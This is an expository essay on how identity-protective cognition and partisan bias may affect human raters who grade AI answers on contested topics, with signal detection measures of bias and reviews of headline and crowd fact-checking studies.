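# Identity-protective cognition in human raters who judge factual answers on contested topics

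## Grading factual answers, and the theory of identity-protective cognition

Identity-protective cognition is people's tendency to judge evidence in ways that keep their beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group whose best-known member is Dan Kahan of Yale Law School, describes people who credit or dismiss evidence "in patterns that reflect the beliefs that predominate in their group". Kahan and others developed the idea to explain why citizens divide along political lines over questions that evidence could in principle settle, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. The same tendency may affect the people AI companies pay to judge their systems' answers, since some of those answers concern the questions on which citizens divide.

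### The rating task

Suppose a user asks an AI system whether a state's restrictions on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. The system replies that violent crime fell in the following years and that the restrictions probably caused part of the fall. A rater, a person usually paid to judge whether answers are accurate, must mark the reply accurate or inaccurate. To do that, the rater has to decide how much a before-and-after comparison proves, whether neighbouring states saw the same fall, and whether "probably" expresses enough uncertainty.

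Gun laws are also a contested topic, because political groups disagree about the facts as well as the policy. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, reports that Americans who value equality and community tend to believe that concealed carry increases crime. Those who value hierarchy and individualism tend to reply that gun control increases crime by making law-abiding people less able to protect themselves. The system's answer supports the egalitarian position, so it is congenial to a rater from that side and uncongenial to a rater from the other.

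Developers collect such verdicts in several formats. For example, a rater may score a single answer or choose the better of two answers to the same question. Written guidelines usually tell raters what counts as accurate and which sources to consult. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise choice is appealing because people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. In their running example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, while another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a current source. The second answer is preferred, but it is unclear from the choice alone whether the person preferred the correct name or the careful manner. If the answers were about gun law, the person's choice could also be influenced by whether they liked the conclusion,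 and that influence could not be separated from the other reasons.

Developers then use the verdicts in preference training, which adjusts a language model towards answers that raters score higher or choose over others. This commonly involves a reward model that learns to predict the ratings. Liu and colleagues describe the human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. Developers also use ratings to test finished models.

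### How much of the grading people still do

People still do some of this work in late 2026. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI has "thousands and thousands of contractors" helping to improve its models, and that it had fired several for handing the work to AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reported that the work included evaluation tasks and that internal rules forbid tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly. OpenAI presumably enforces this ban because it wants human judgment. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, noted that Google also has thousands of quality raters who help test its search and AI results.

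Evaluators may judge tone and usefulness as well as accuracy, so these headcounts give only a loose upper limit on how many people grade facts. *Achieving 95%+ Factual Accuracy With Human QA Over 5000+ Prompts*, a marketing piece from Turing, which sells this service, gives more specific evidence. It describes a frontier AI laboratory that used human labels on more than 5,000 prompts to improve its model's factuality.

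AI graders now work alongside these people and outperform them on some tasks. RAND compared several ways of having a language model grade answers. The simplest, which gives the model a single written rubric (a statement of what a good answer must contain), matched or beat nonexpert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between paired answers, says those votes may not reflect factual accuracy because checking facts by hand is slow. It therefore now takes a random sample of these comparisons, breaks each answer into separate claims, and has AI search agents check the claims that can be verified online.

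Specialists find the work hard too. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a controlled study in which PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI research reports in their own fields. Without assistance, they got 60.8% right on a hidden set of claims with known answers. That figure does not show whether their errors leaned in a political direction. The paper also notes that developers conventionally treat experts' labels as the correct answers and score models against them. Human judgment can therefore shape an automated grader even when no person reads the answers it scores. Public accounts do not make clear how developers divide factual grading between people and machines.

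### From cultural theory to motivated reasoning

Kahan's theory has an older root in *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice the dangers whose recognition supports their preferred way of organising society. Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes the two dimensions of their scheme. "Group" is how much people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves, and "grid" is how far sex, descent, office and similar rankings fix who may do what.

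The theory links these outlooks to beliefs about risk through blame, because a community that regards conduct as dangerous has grounds to restrict it and to censure those who engage in it. On this theory, individualists dismiss environmental warnings because accepting them would invite limits on commerce. Hierarchists see the same warnings as an accusation against the people in charge. Egalitarians readily believe the warnings because they already resent industry as a source of inequality.

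Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people hold these beliefs because the beliefs sustain their way of life. Many social scientists reject functional explanations like this one, which seem to imply that a group has purposes of its own. Kahan instead looked for processes in individual minds. In his later work, the central process is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion.

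The standard account of that process is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion whatever it may be, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion. A directional goal influences which memories and rules of inference come to mind. People who want to believe that they will succeed academically, for example, may recall more of their past successes than of their failures. They do not notice the selection, so they keep what Kunda, taking the phrase from earlier researchers, called an "illusion of objectivity". But they reach the desired conclusion only if they can assemble a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they often accept an unwelcome conclusion when the evidence for it is strong.

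A rater who wants the gun-law answer to be wrong can point to a nationwide fall in crime or a change in policing, while one who wants it to be right can point to studies that agree with it. These are all legitimate considerations, and both raters may feel that they have been careful. If the answer only gave the date the law took effect, neither rater would have many such arguments available, and Kunda's account implies that politics should matter little.

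### Measuring cultural outlook

To test the theory, researchers had to measure people's outlooks. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky, had given each worldview its own scale, but this allowed one person to score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. Kahan and his collaborators instead used two continuous scales, which together give each person a single position.

The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale asks how far people agree with statements such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country", and with opposing statements, such as that society would be better off if wealth were distributed more equally. The individualism–communitarianism scale asks about complaints of government interference and the opposing view that society must meet everyone's basic needs. A short version has six items per scale. Its reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, is 0.84 for the first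 scale and 0.76 for the second. Alpha reaches 1 when the items are perfectly consistent with each other, and the usual minimum is 0.70.

Douglas herself objected that the scales feel distinctly American. Kahan concedes that they would probably perform poorly if simply translated, and replies that each population needs its own indicators of the underlying outlooks. The objection has some force for rating work, because raters may work outside the country whose politics the answer concerns. Gun regulation, for example, divides Americans by party but is far less polarised in many other countries (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*), so a rater in one of those countries may have no group position to protect.

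### Why fitting belief to group can pay

Kahan's *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* compares the consequences of two mistakes to explain why anyone would have a directional goal about something as remote as the composition of the atmosphere.

A person who wrongly concludes that human activity is not warming the climate, and who shops, votes and argues accordingly, does not put themselves or anyone they love at greater risk, because one consumer or voter has too little influence to alter the climate or climate policy. But if a position on climate has become a sign of which side someone is on, a person who departs from the view that prevails among friends and colleagues may lose their trust or respect, and the loss can be material as well as emotional. If *H* is the harm that climate change would do to this person, *p* is the chance that their own belief changes the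 outcome, and *S* is the social harm they would suffer for dissenting, then they are better off siding with the group whenever *S* is greater than *p* × *H*. Since *p* is close to zero, that holds even when *H* is enormous.

Kahan concludes that identity-protective cognition is a way of using reason that works well for the individual. He also calls it collectively disastrous, because members of a society who all reason this way will not agree on the evidence they need to protect themselves.

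The argument applies only where a factual position has become a sign of group identity. Kahan has good evidence that this has happened with climate in the United States. In a national sample of about 2,000 people surveyed in 2014, the correlation between political outlook and perceived risk from global warming was 0.65 in absolute value, nearly the same as the correlation between party and ideology (0.64). About 75% of those on the left of the scale believed that human activity is the main cause of warming, against 22% of those on the right. These figures show that the belief marks identity, but not how it came to do so. People could also arrive at this pattern by trusting different newspapers.

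A second gap is that a belief's usefulness does not explain how a person comes to hold it. Kahan supposes that social pressures favour styles of reasoning that protect a person's standing, and that the motive operates unconsciously. This is plausible, but it is an added hypothesis that the comparison of consequences does not establish.

### Two predictions about skill

A more familiar explanation is that people disagree about such facts because they know too little or think too hastily. Kahan calls one version the bounded rationality position, which holds that people rely on quick, associative judgment where the evidence calls for slow, deliberate analysis. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein held a similar view and wanted to shift decisions about risk to expert agencies. According to Kahan's account on the Cultural Cognition Project website, Sunstein answered his critics by saying that cultural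 cognition is itself largely a result of bounded rationality.

The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about better reasoners. For the gun-law answer, the partisan gap is the share of raters who mark it accurate among those who find it congenial, minus the share among those who find it uncongenial. Suppose the answer is accurate, and the shares among raters with weak reasoning skills are 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points (all numbers here are invented). If haste and ignorance produce the gap, skilled raters on both sides should recognise good evidence, and their shares might be 85% and 80%, a gap of 5 points.

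If identity protection produces the gap, the gap should be wider among skilled raters, because they can follow technical material, find the weak point in an unwelcome study, and see sooner what a finding implies for their group's standing. Their shares might be 80% and 30%. On uncontested questions, they should grade more accurately than less skilled raters.

Kahan also considers a third position, that traits such as dogmatism make conservatives especially prone to motivated reasoning. Comparing the personal consequences of dissent with those of factual error gives no reason to expect this, since dissent can seriously harm a member of any group.

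If the first prediction is right, an employer who selects raters with stricter tests of reasoning would see less disagreement between raters of opposite politics. If the second is right, the same tests would select people who make fewer mistakes in general but disagree more about guns. Subject expertise may have a different effect. A criminologist's reputation among colleagues depends partly on getting crime statistics right, so wanting their respect could encourage accuracy.

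### A paid rater with no audience

Kahan's argument compares the consequences for a citizen of getting a fact wrong with those of disagreeing with friends, and both are different for a rater. A citizen loses nothing by being wrong about gun laws, but a rater may lose work if an audit finds too many errors. Friends hear a citizen's opinions and never see the verdicts a rater submits anonymously. If people weighed these consequences afresh for each judgment, the argument would give this rater no reason to be partisan.

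Kahan describes an unconscious "identity self-defense", and a person who has reasoned that way for years may well continue to do so at work. Identity can also affect reasoning without an audience. Hutmacher and colleagues think the strength of motivated reasoning most likely depends on relevance to a person's self-concept, though they want more research on whether this explains every case. Kahan's 2013 study also suggests that an audience is unnecessary. It found ideologically motivated reasoning among 1,750 American subjects from the polling firm YouGov's online panel, who presumably answered out of sight of their political friends. However, a survey panel does not audit its members' opinions, so the study does not show what effect auditing would have.

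In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected others to evaluate them, or expected to have to justify their judgments, relied less on first impressions and less on ethnic stereotypes when they graded essays. In other experiments, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. But the subjects in this research had no reason to prefer one conclusion over another. A rater can want to be accurate and also want the gun law to have failed, and Hutmacher and colleagues argue that both goals can be strong at once. Paying such a rater for accuracy gives them no information about which verdict is accurate. An audit can provide that information only if the project has a trustworthy reference verdict, from experts, fact-checkers or official data, against which to score the rater's.

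The wording of the question may matter as much as the audience. In his measurement article, Kahan compares answers to a true-or-false item stating that humans developed from earlier species of animals. Among people of average science comprehension, about 80% of the less religious and about 30% of the more religious answered correctly. The difference disappeared when the item opened with the words "According to the theory of evolution". Religious respondents knew the scientific position, but under the first wording they had to profess a belief to answer correctly. Guidelines that define accuracy as agreement with the published research might similarly let a rater grade the gun-law answer without endorsing it. The parallel is imperfect because evolutionary theory has one well-known answer, and research on a gun law may not.

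Few studies record the politics of people who grade AI answers and compare their verdicts on contested topics with reference verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, in which people judge whether news headlines, articles or political claims are true, answer factual survey questions, assess the quality of research that favours one side, or interpret tables of results. The motivated numeracy experiment, for example, used a table of invented data on a handgun ban. Headlines often name a publisher or politician, a cue that an AI answer may lack. Interpreting a table requires one inference from a few numbers, whereas an AI answer can mix a dozen true and false claims. Survey respondents state their own beliefs, while raters judge someone else's statement, often under written guidelines and for weeks at a time.

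## Measuring political bias in a rater's verdicts

An AI developer who suspects that politics affects some raters' grading could give raters claims that already have reference verdicts, mixed in with their ordinary work, and count each rater's mistakes. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference, but a rater with a strong political bias can be exactly as accurate as a rater with none.

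### Two raters with the same accuracy

The table shows how two invented raters, A and B, each judged 40 claims, ten of each kind. A rater accepts a claim by calling it true.

| Kind of claim | A accepts | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| True, congenial | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False, congenial | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| True, uncongenial | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False, uncongenial | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Raters A and B each judge 28 of the 40 claims correctly, or 70%. Ten of A's 12 mistakes favour A's own side, because A accepts five false claims that support it and rejects five true claims that go against it. Six of B's 12 mistakes favour each side.

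A's bias appears only when an analyst sorts the claims by which side the correct verdict suits. A gets 90% right when it suits A's own side, as it does for true congenial claims and false uncongenial ones. On the other 20 claims, where the correct verdict suits the opposing side, A gets 50% right, which is no better than guessing. Comparing accuracy on congenial and uncongenial claims misses this bias because A scores 70% on each.

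Accuracy on false claims alone is misleading, because a rater who called every claim false would score 100%. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, cite an intervention that seemed to make people better at spotting false news but had only made them more likely to call any news false.

A developer could instead count disagreements between raters of opposite politics, which requires no reference verdict. Suppose that 80% of left-wing raters and 40% of right-wing raters accept a true claim about sea-level rise. The right-wing raters may be rejecting it because it conflicts with their politics. The left-wing raters may be accepting anything that makes climate change look serious, including false claims, or they may know more about sea levels. The 40-point gap alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Agreement doesn't rule out bias either, because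 two raters with the same politics can share a bias.

### Truth sensitivity and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons someone might accept a false claim. The person may be poor at telling true claims from false ones, or may need little convincing. The theory applies to any yes-or-no judgment about two classes of things, such as whether a noisy recording contains a faint tone.

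A rater's verdict on a claim has four possible outcomes. Accepting a true claim is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting a false claim is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of true claims the rater accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false claims the rater accepts.

The theory assumes that each claim strikes the rater as more or less plausible. True claims seem more plausible on average, but there is overlap, so a graph of plausibility has two overlapping bell curves, one for true claims and one for false. The rater accepts every claim above some cutoff. Truth sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The acceptance threshold, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks. If the curves have the same width, both quantities follow from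 the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. A d′ of 0 means the rater does no better than chance. A negative c means the rater tends to accept claims, and a positive c means the rater tends to reject them.

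On congenial claims, A has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 50%:

d′ = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28

c = −½ (1.28 + 0) = −0.64

On uncongenial claims, the rates are 50% and 10%:

d′ = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28

c = −½ (0 − 1.28) = +0.64

A is therefore equally good at telling true from false in both sets, but an uncongenial claim has to be much more convincing before A accepts it. Partisan bias is the difference between the two thresholds, which is 1.28 for A. B has a d′ of 1.05 and a threshold of 0 in both sets, so B's partisan bias is 0. Treating the two sets separately matters because pooling all 40 claims would give A a d′ of 1.05 and a threshold of 0, the same as B's.

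Ten claims of each kind are too few for a precise score. If A had accepted eight true congenial claims instead of nine, the threshold for that set would have been −0.42 instead of −0.64. If A had accepted all ten, the formula would have failed, because z is infinite at 100%. Researchers usually replace 100% with a slightly lower rate, which is 95% for a set of ten.

The method can also be adapted for raters who choose between two answers. Suppose each answer supports a different side and only one is accurate. Choosing the answer that supports the rater's own side counts as a hit if that answer is accurate and as a false alarm if it is not. A negative c then means that the rater leans towards their own side.

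### Americans judging political headlines

In *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation* (2023), Gawronski, Ng and Luke used these measures in four experiments with 2,423 Americans, roughly half Democrats and half Republicans, recruited through the paid research platform Prolific. Participants read 60 political headlines, 15 of each kind, with no source shown. About half of the participants judged whether the headlines were true. The rest said only whether they would share them online, and their decisions were almost unrelated to whether the headlines were true.

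In the fourth experiment, 289 people judged whether headlines were true. Their average d′ was 0.58 for congenial headlines and 0.55 for uncongenial ones, and their average thresholds were −0.23 and +0.57, respectively. A rater with exactly these scores would accept more false congenial headlines (about 48%) than true uncongenial ones (38%), along with 70% of true congenial headlines and 20% of false uncongenial ones.

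People's truth sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell true from false, was at most weakly correlated with their partisan bias, with correlations from −0.02 to 0.17 across the experiments. In the second experiment, the researchers asked some people for their first reaction within seven seconds and let others think as long as they liked. The extra time raised truth sensitivity slightly but had no detectable effect on partisan bias. A developer who tested raters only for truth sensitivity would probably miss most of the biased ones.

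Gawronski and colleagues also compared how well the two measures predicted belief in false headlines. They calculated each person's scores from half of the headlines and used them to predict that person's verdicts on the other half. Partisan bias was a much better predictor. This result depends partly on the choice of headlines. The researchers kept only those that both Democrats and Republicans recognised as clearly partisan, and dropped true ones that seemed too widely known. Both choices let politics influence verdicts more, and knowledge less, than a typical batch of AI answers would.

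The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand define partisan bias differently and reach the opposite conclusion. By their definition, a biased person is worse at telling true from false among congenial claims than among uncongenial ones. They found that people are, if anything, better at it among congenial claims, and concluded that partisan bias does not explain belief in misinformation. Rater A is unbiased by this definition, since A's d′ is the same in both sets. The definition is a reasonable way to study whether politics makes people less discerning, but the threshold is more useful to someone collecting verdicts, because it reflects the fact that ten of A's 12 mistakes favour one side.

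Sultan and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger dataset, which combined 256,337 judgments of headlines from 31 American experiments. Average accuracy was 67.9%, close to that of A and B. People were more likely to accept headlines that matched their politics, but this match had no clear effect on how well they told true headlines from false ones.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, used 80 claims per person. The average difference between thresholds for congenial and uncongenial claims was 0.66 for political headlines and 0.90 for claims about COVID-19 vaccines, which counted as congenial if they fitted the person's attitude to the vaccines. They measured 15 traits, including self-esteem, intellectual humility and the need to belong, and none reliably predicted this difference in both studies. A developer probably cannot identify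 biased raters with a personality questionnaire, and would have to examine their verdicts on claims that favour each side.

### A bias score for individual people

*Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (Stolp, Finn and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scale for comparing individuals. The researchers tested it on 446 Germans in July 2024 and another 1,359 that December, using quotas to make both samples resemble the population in age, gender, education and voting. Participants judged short claims about two subjects: climate and energy, and security and migration. The facts came from sources such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and German police statistics, and the researchers avoided causal or evaluative wording.

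The scale has four kinds of claim, since each claim is either true or false and the correct answer suits either the left or the right. The true claims include that the Arctic's summer ice covered about a third more area in 1980 than it does today, which suits the left, and that an electric car takes more energy to build than a car with a combustion engine, which suits the right. The false claims include that Germany emits significantly less carbon dioxide per person than China, which it suits the left to reject, and that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still increasing every year, which it suits the right to reject.

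The bias score compares a person's accuracy when the correct verdict suits the right with their accuracy when it suits the left:

b′ = z(correct rate on right-congenial verdicts) − z(correct rate on left-congenial verdicts)

If rater A is on the right, the two rates are 90% and 50%, and b′ is 1.28 − 0 = +1.28. If A is on the left, b′ is −1.28. B gets 70% right in both cases and scores 0. Unlike c, b′ is not a threshold. It has the same size as A's partisan bias only because A's figures are symmetrical. Without that symmetry, the two measures would differ somewhat.

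In both samples, the correlation between people's b′ on climate and their b′ on security was 0.35, so people whose mistakes favoured the right on one subject tended to do the same on the other. The strength of the bias was much less consistent. When Stolp and colleagues ignored its direction, the correlation fell to 0.10 in the larger sample. A test on climate claims would give only a rough idea of how biased the same rater is about crime.

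The strength of the bias had little connection with knowledge or education. In the larger sample, it correlated at 0.15 with political knowledge, 0.01 with education and −0.09 with d′. These figures do not support the idea that bias results mainly from ignorance, and they only faintly support the idea that knowledge increases it.

The researchers also asked whether party or values better predicted the direction of the bias. They placed each person's party on a scale from far left to far right and measured five values, such as concern for tradition and opposition to immigration. With age and sex included, party explained 28.5% of the variation in b′ and values explained 44.9%. Adding party to values raised this by only two percentage points, to 46.9%.

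This result may overstate the importance of values. Two of the value questions were whether climate change worries the respondent and whether the growing number of foreigners does. Those questions are close to the subjects of the factual claims, and a person who believes that emissions are rising has a reason to worry about the climate. The researchers also used ten questions to measure values and only one to measure party. The result doesn't count against identity-protective cognition, because the groups in Kahan's theory share a cultural outlook and need not be parties. It suggests that a developer who records only raters' party could miss much of the bias, at least in a country with several parties.

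### What the German scale can measure

Stolp and colleagues checked the scale's reliability by comparing people's scores on two halves of the test. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, reliability was 0.65 for b′, which is acceptable for comparing groups but poor for judging one person. It was only 0.23 for d′, so the weak correlation between d′ and bias proves little. The researchers blame the small number of claims and their difficulty, which left many people close to guessing. More claims probably help. In studies by Hubeny and colleagues that used 80 claims, the reliability of d′ was 0.68 for politics and 0.85 for vaccines, although they used a different statistic (Cronbach's alpha).

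A person who scores 0 on the German scale is not necessarily neutral. In the first sample, people were right about 76% of the time on security claims where the correct verdict suited the right, and about 52% of the time where it suited the left, so the average b′ for security was +0.61. Germans may lean right on crime and migration, but the claims whose correct verdict suited the left may also have been harder for everyone. After adjusting for the difficulty of each claim, the researchers still found that people did better when the correct verdict matched their politics. This supports using b′ to rank people from left to right, but it does not locate the neutral point. The strength of someone's bias is their distance from that point, so its weak links with knowledge and education are uncertain too.

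The researchers began with 30 claims and kept 20. They generally kept a claim only if political orientation and political knowledge both predicted, in the expected direction, who would judge it correctly. This is a sensible way to build a scale that distinguishes between people, because a claim that left and right judge equally well doesn't help measure bias. But the scale can't be used to estimate the average size of the bias over all factual questions. Estimating that would require choosing claims without first checking whether political orientation predicted the answers.

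Gawronski and colleagues chose headlines by their perceived slant, not by whether Democrats and Republicans answered them differently. This makes their averages less circular, but they still describe only strongly partisan material.

Both tests are simpler than grading AI answers. Participants judged one sentence at a time from what they already knew, while a rater may have to assess several paragraphs and may be able to look things up. The method can still apply to longer answers if each has a single clear reference verdict.

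### When the reference verdict leans one way

All these scores assume the reference verdicts are right. Random errors in the reference make every rater look less sensitive to truth. Errors that favour one side do more harm, because they make some raters look biased and hide the bias of others.

Suppose a test contains 20 claims that favour the left and 20 that favour the right, and half of each are true. The fact-checkers lean left, and they wrongly mark two false left-wing claims as true and two true right-wing claims as false. A rater who judges all 40 claims correctly will appear to have made four mistakes, all favouring the right. With the usual adjustment for rates of 0% and 100%, this rater's thresholds will be +0.28 for left-wing claims and −0.28 for right-wing ones, which looks like a right-wing bias. A rater who repeats the fact-checkers' four errors will get a perfect score.

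Averaging over equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing raters reduces this problem, because the leaning reference exaggerates one group's bias and understates the other's, and the two errors roughly cancel out. The average partisan bias that Gawronski and colleagues report is therefore not much affected.

Comparisons between the two sides are more vulnerable to bias in how the test items were chosen. Sultan and colleagues found that Republicans were worse than Democrats at telling true headlines from false ones, and suggested that the parties' supporters live in different information environments. They also noted that researchers take false headlines mainly from fact-checking organisations and true ones mainly from mainstream outlets, so the two sets may differ systematically. If either source leans one way, some of the difference between the parties could come from the choice of headlines.

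Fact-checkers can influence a test of political bias even when all their verdicts are right, because they choose which claims to check. In the first pilot study by Gawronski and colleagues, 32 false pro-Republican headlines passed the screening for partisanship, compared with 19 false pro-Democratic ones. There may have been more false claims that favoured Republicans, or fact-checkers may have examined more of them. The researchers used 15 headlines from each side and matched them for familiarity, but one set could still have been more convincing than the other.

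Some researchers test for bias without relying on fact-checkers. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (2024) used 20 politically charged findings from academic journals that few people were likely to know, with half rewritten to contradict the original result. This removes the influence of fact-checkers' choices but makes the test depend on what journals publish, which may also lean one way, and on individual findings, which may be wrong.

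Official statistics are a firmer standard for narrow descriptive claims, such as those in the German scale. But many answers on contested topics are about causes, and official statistics can't show whether a gun law "probably caused part of the fall" in violent crime. Developers would need experts to judge such claims, and the specialists who checked AI research reports made many mistakes even in their own fields. If experts with different politics disagree about a claim, the fact that a rater disagrees with the majority is poor evidence of bias.

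The claims with the firmest reference verdicts often leave the least room for argument and so, on Kunda's account, the least room for motivated reasoning. A test of raters built from official figures may therefore understate how biased the same raters are when they grade causal answers.

### Why a threshold does not reveal a motive

Even with perfect reference verdicts, c and b′ describe a pattern in a rater's verdicts and do not show what produced it. A formula in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* makes the reason clear. It gives the best threshold for someone who knows how likely each kind of stimulus is and what each kind of mistake costs. Applied to factual claims, it becomes:

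best c = (1/d′) × ln [(P(false) × cost of accepting a false claim) / (P(true) × cost of rejecting a true claim)]

Here P(true) and P(false) are the shares of claims that the rater expects to be true and false, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose A cares only about accuracy, so both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but expects 69% of congenial claims and 31% of uncongenial ones to be true. The best thresholds are then −0.64 for congenial claims and +0.64 for uncongenial ones, which are the thresholds A has. A's expectation is wrong for this test, in which half the claims of each kind are true, but A could have formed it honestly from reading elsewhere.

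A could instead expect half of each kind to be true, but feel that a mistake that hurts their own side is about 2.3 times as bad as one that helps it. The best thresholds would again be −0.64 and +0.64. The 40 verdicts could be identical whether A has a mistaken expectation, as in the first case, or is protecting a side, as in the second. Because the formula multiplies A's expectations by how bad each mistake feels, no calculation from the verdicts alone, including b′, can separate the two.

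Expectations can shift a threshold even when people have no political side to protect. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* (2025) describes two experiments, with 43 and 39 people, on detecting a barely perceptible touch. The average threshold was 0.21 lower when the researchers told participants that a touch was likely than when they told them it was unlikely. Stolp and colleagues therefore treat b′ as a measure of behaviour and leave its cause open. An experiment by Gawronski and colleagues that tested motive against prior belief gave no clear answer.

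## How closely verdicts follow politics in rating tasks

Most of the evidence on how much partisan bias employers can expect in paid rating work comes from crowd fact-checking, in which researchers pay ordinary people to judge whether claims are true and compare their verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. Crowd fact-checking resembles AI grading more than opinion surveys do, because the raters are paid and often have to look for evidence.

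### Statements by politicians

In 2020, a group centred on the University of Udine in Italy published two experiments that later research builds on. In one, American crowd workers (people paid to do short online jobs) judged 120 statements by American politicians, with ten workers per statement. The statements and reference verdicts came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation that sorts claims into six levels, from "true" down to "pants on fire". Each worker judged one statement from each level and gave a web page as evidence.

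La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro (2020), in *Crowdsourcing truthfulness*, report that raters' political background clearly affected their judgements. Raters tended to trust statements that fitted their own beliefs, even when experts had marked them false. In a later summary, La Barbera, Soprano and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking at Scale with Crowdsourcing*, describe raters as more indulgent towards politicians of their own party, but give no figure for the difference. They also found that more than 70% of the evidence raters cited came from PolitiFact's own website. Many raters had therefore probably seen the reference verdict, which should have pulled Democrats and Republicans towards the same answer. The experiment may understate how much politics would affect their verdicts if they couldn't look the answer up.

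For *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), Roitero, Soprano and colleagues recruited about 600 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for online jobs. Each rater judged six American statements that PolitiFact had checked and three statements by Australian politicians. One of the American statements was that Florida ranks first in the nation for access to free prekindergarten, which PolitiFact rated mostly true. Raters saw who had made each statement and in what year, and they were given a search tool that left out the fact-checkers' sites.

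The researchers gave each rater a discernment score, which is higher the better the person's ratings separate true statements from false ones, relative to other raters. Liberals averaged 0.245 and conservatives −0.208. That gap is about a third of a standard deviation, so in a group with equal numbers of both it would account for less than 3% of the variation in scores. The gap was slightly larger between opponents of a wall along the Mexican border, who averaged 0.173, and supporters, who averaged −0.377. Scores did not differ significantly by party affiliation or by opinion on environmental regulation to prevent climate change, but only 11% of raters opposed such regulation, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

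These figures compare how accurate the groups were, not how far they favoured their own side. The statements came equally from both main parties, so raters A and B in the earlier invented example would have had similar discernment scores, although A is strongly biased and B is not. Raters could therefore have been biased even though the parties' scores didn't differ. The gap between liberals and conservatives could also have arisen without partisan bias, since conservatives may have known less about these particular statements or disagreed with PolitiFact's standards.

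Raters also disagreed a lot for reasons that had little to do with American politics. Roitero and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.07 and 0.13, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Agreement was in this range for the Australian statements too, although few Americans have a side to defend in Australian politics. But averaging ten ratings per statement cancelled out much of this disagreement. After the researchers merged PolitiFact's six levels into two, the average ratings for true and false statements differed clearly.

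### A general tendency to overrate truth

In 2022, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues published *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, a study that looked for several kinds of systematic bias. They explored existing ratings of the same 180 statements by 200 MTurk workers, then wrote down their predictions before testing them on new American raters. The paper describes 200 new rating tasks but also reports that 302 people completed the work. The researchers converted every verdict to −1 for false, 0 for in between or 1 for true. A rater's error is their verdict minus the expert's, so a positive error means the rater trusted the statement too much.

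The new raters' average error was +0.33, equivalent to marking one statement in three a level too high and getting the rest right. This is a low threshold for accepting statements in general, which is different from partisan bias. Participants in the headline experiments by Gawronski, Ng and Luke showed the opposite tendency, leaning slightly towards rejecting headlines overall.

People overrated a statement more if they liked the politician who made it. The correlation was 0.25, so liking accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors. The planned test found no significant effect of belonging to the same party as the politician (p = 0.112), though the exploratory data had shown a slight trend toward one, especially among Republicans. Because people overrated nearly everything, the average rater in the exploratory data judged other parties' statements more accurately than their own party's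 by trusting them less.

The null result on party is weak evidence that party doesn't matter. Two of the four parties in the test were Australian, which diluted any effect of American loyalties. Some raters may also have answered the political questions carelessly. In the new sample, 53% called themselves Democrats, but only 25% of all raters disagreed with building the border wall. Roitero and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew survey in which 93% of Democrats and people who leaned Democratic opposed it. At that rate, Democrats who opposed the wall should have made up about 49% of all raters.

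One possible explanation is that some raters chose the agreeable end of every scale. They would then rate statements as truer than they were and report that they liked the speakers, felt confident, and believed strongly in science. Draws and colleagues did find larger errors among more confident raters and, to their surprise, among those with a stronger belief in science. If careless agreement produced much of this pattern, the correlation between liking and error is partly an artefact, and the added noise could have hidden a real party effect.

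Raters can overrate one party's statements for reasons other than their own politics. Among the Australian statements, they overrated those from the Labor Party by 0.51 on average and those from the Liberal Party by only 0.08. The American raters are unlikely to favour Labor so strongly, so the Labor statements in the set probably sounded more plausible than they were. An AI developer who finds that raters are too generous to left-wing answers could wrongly blame the raters' politics.

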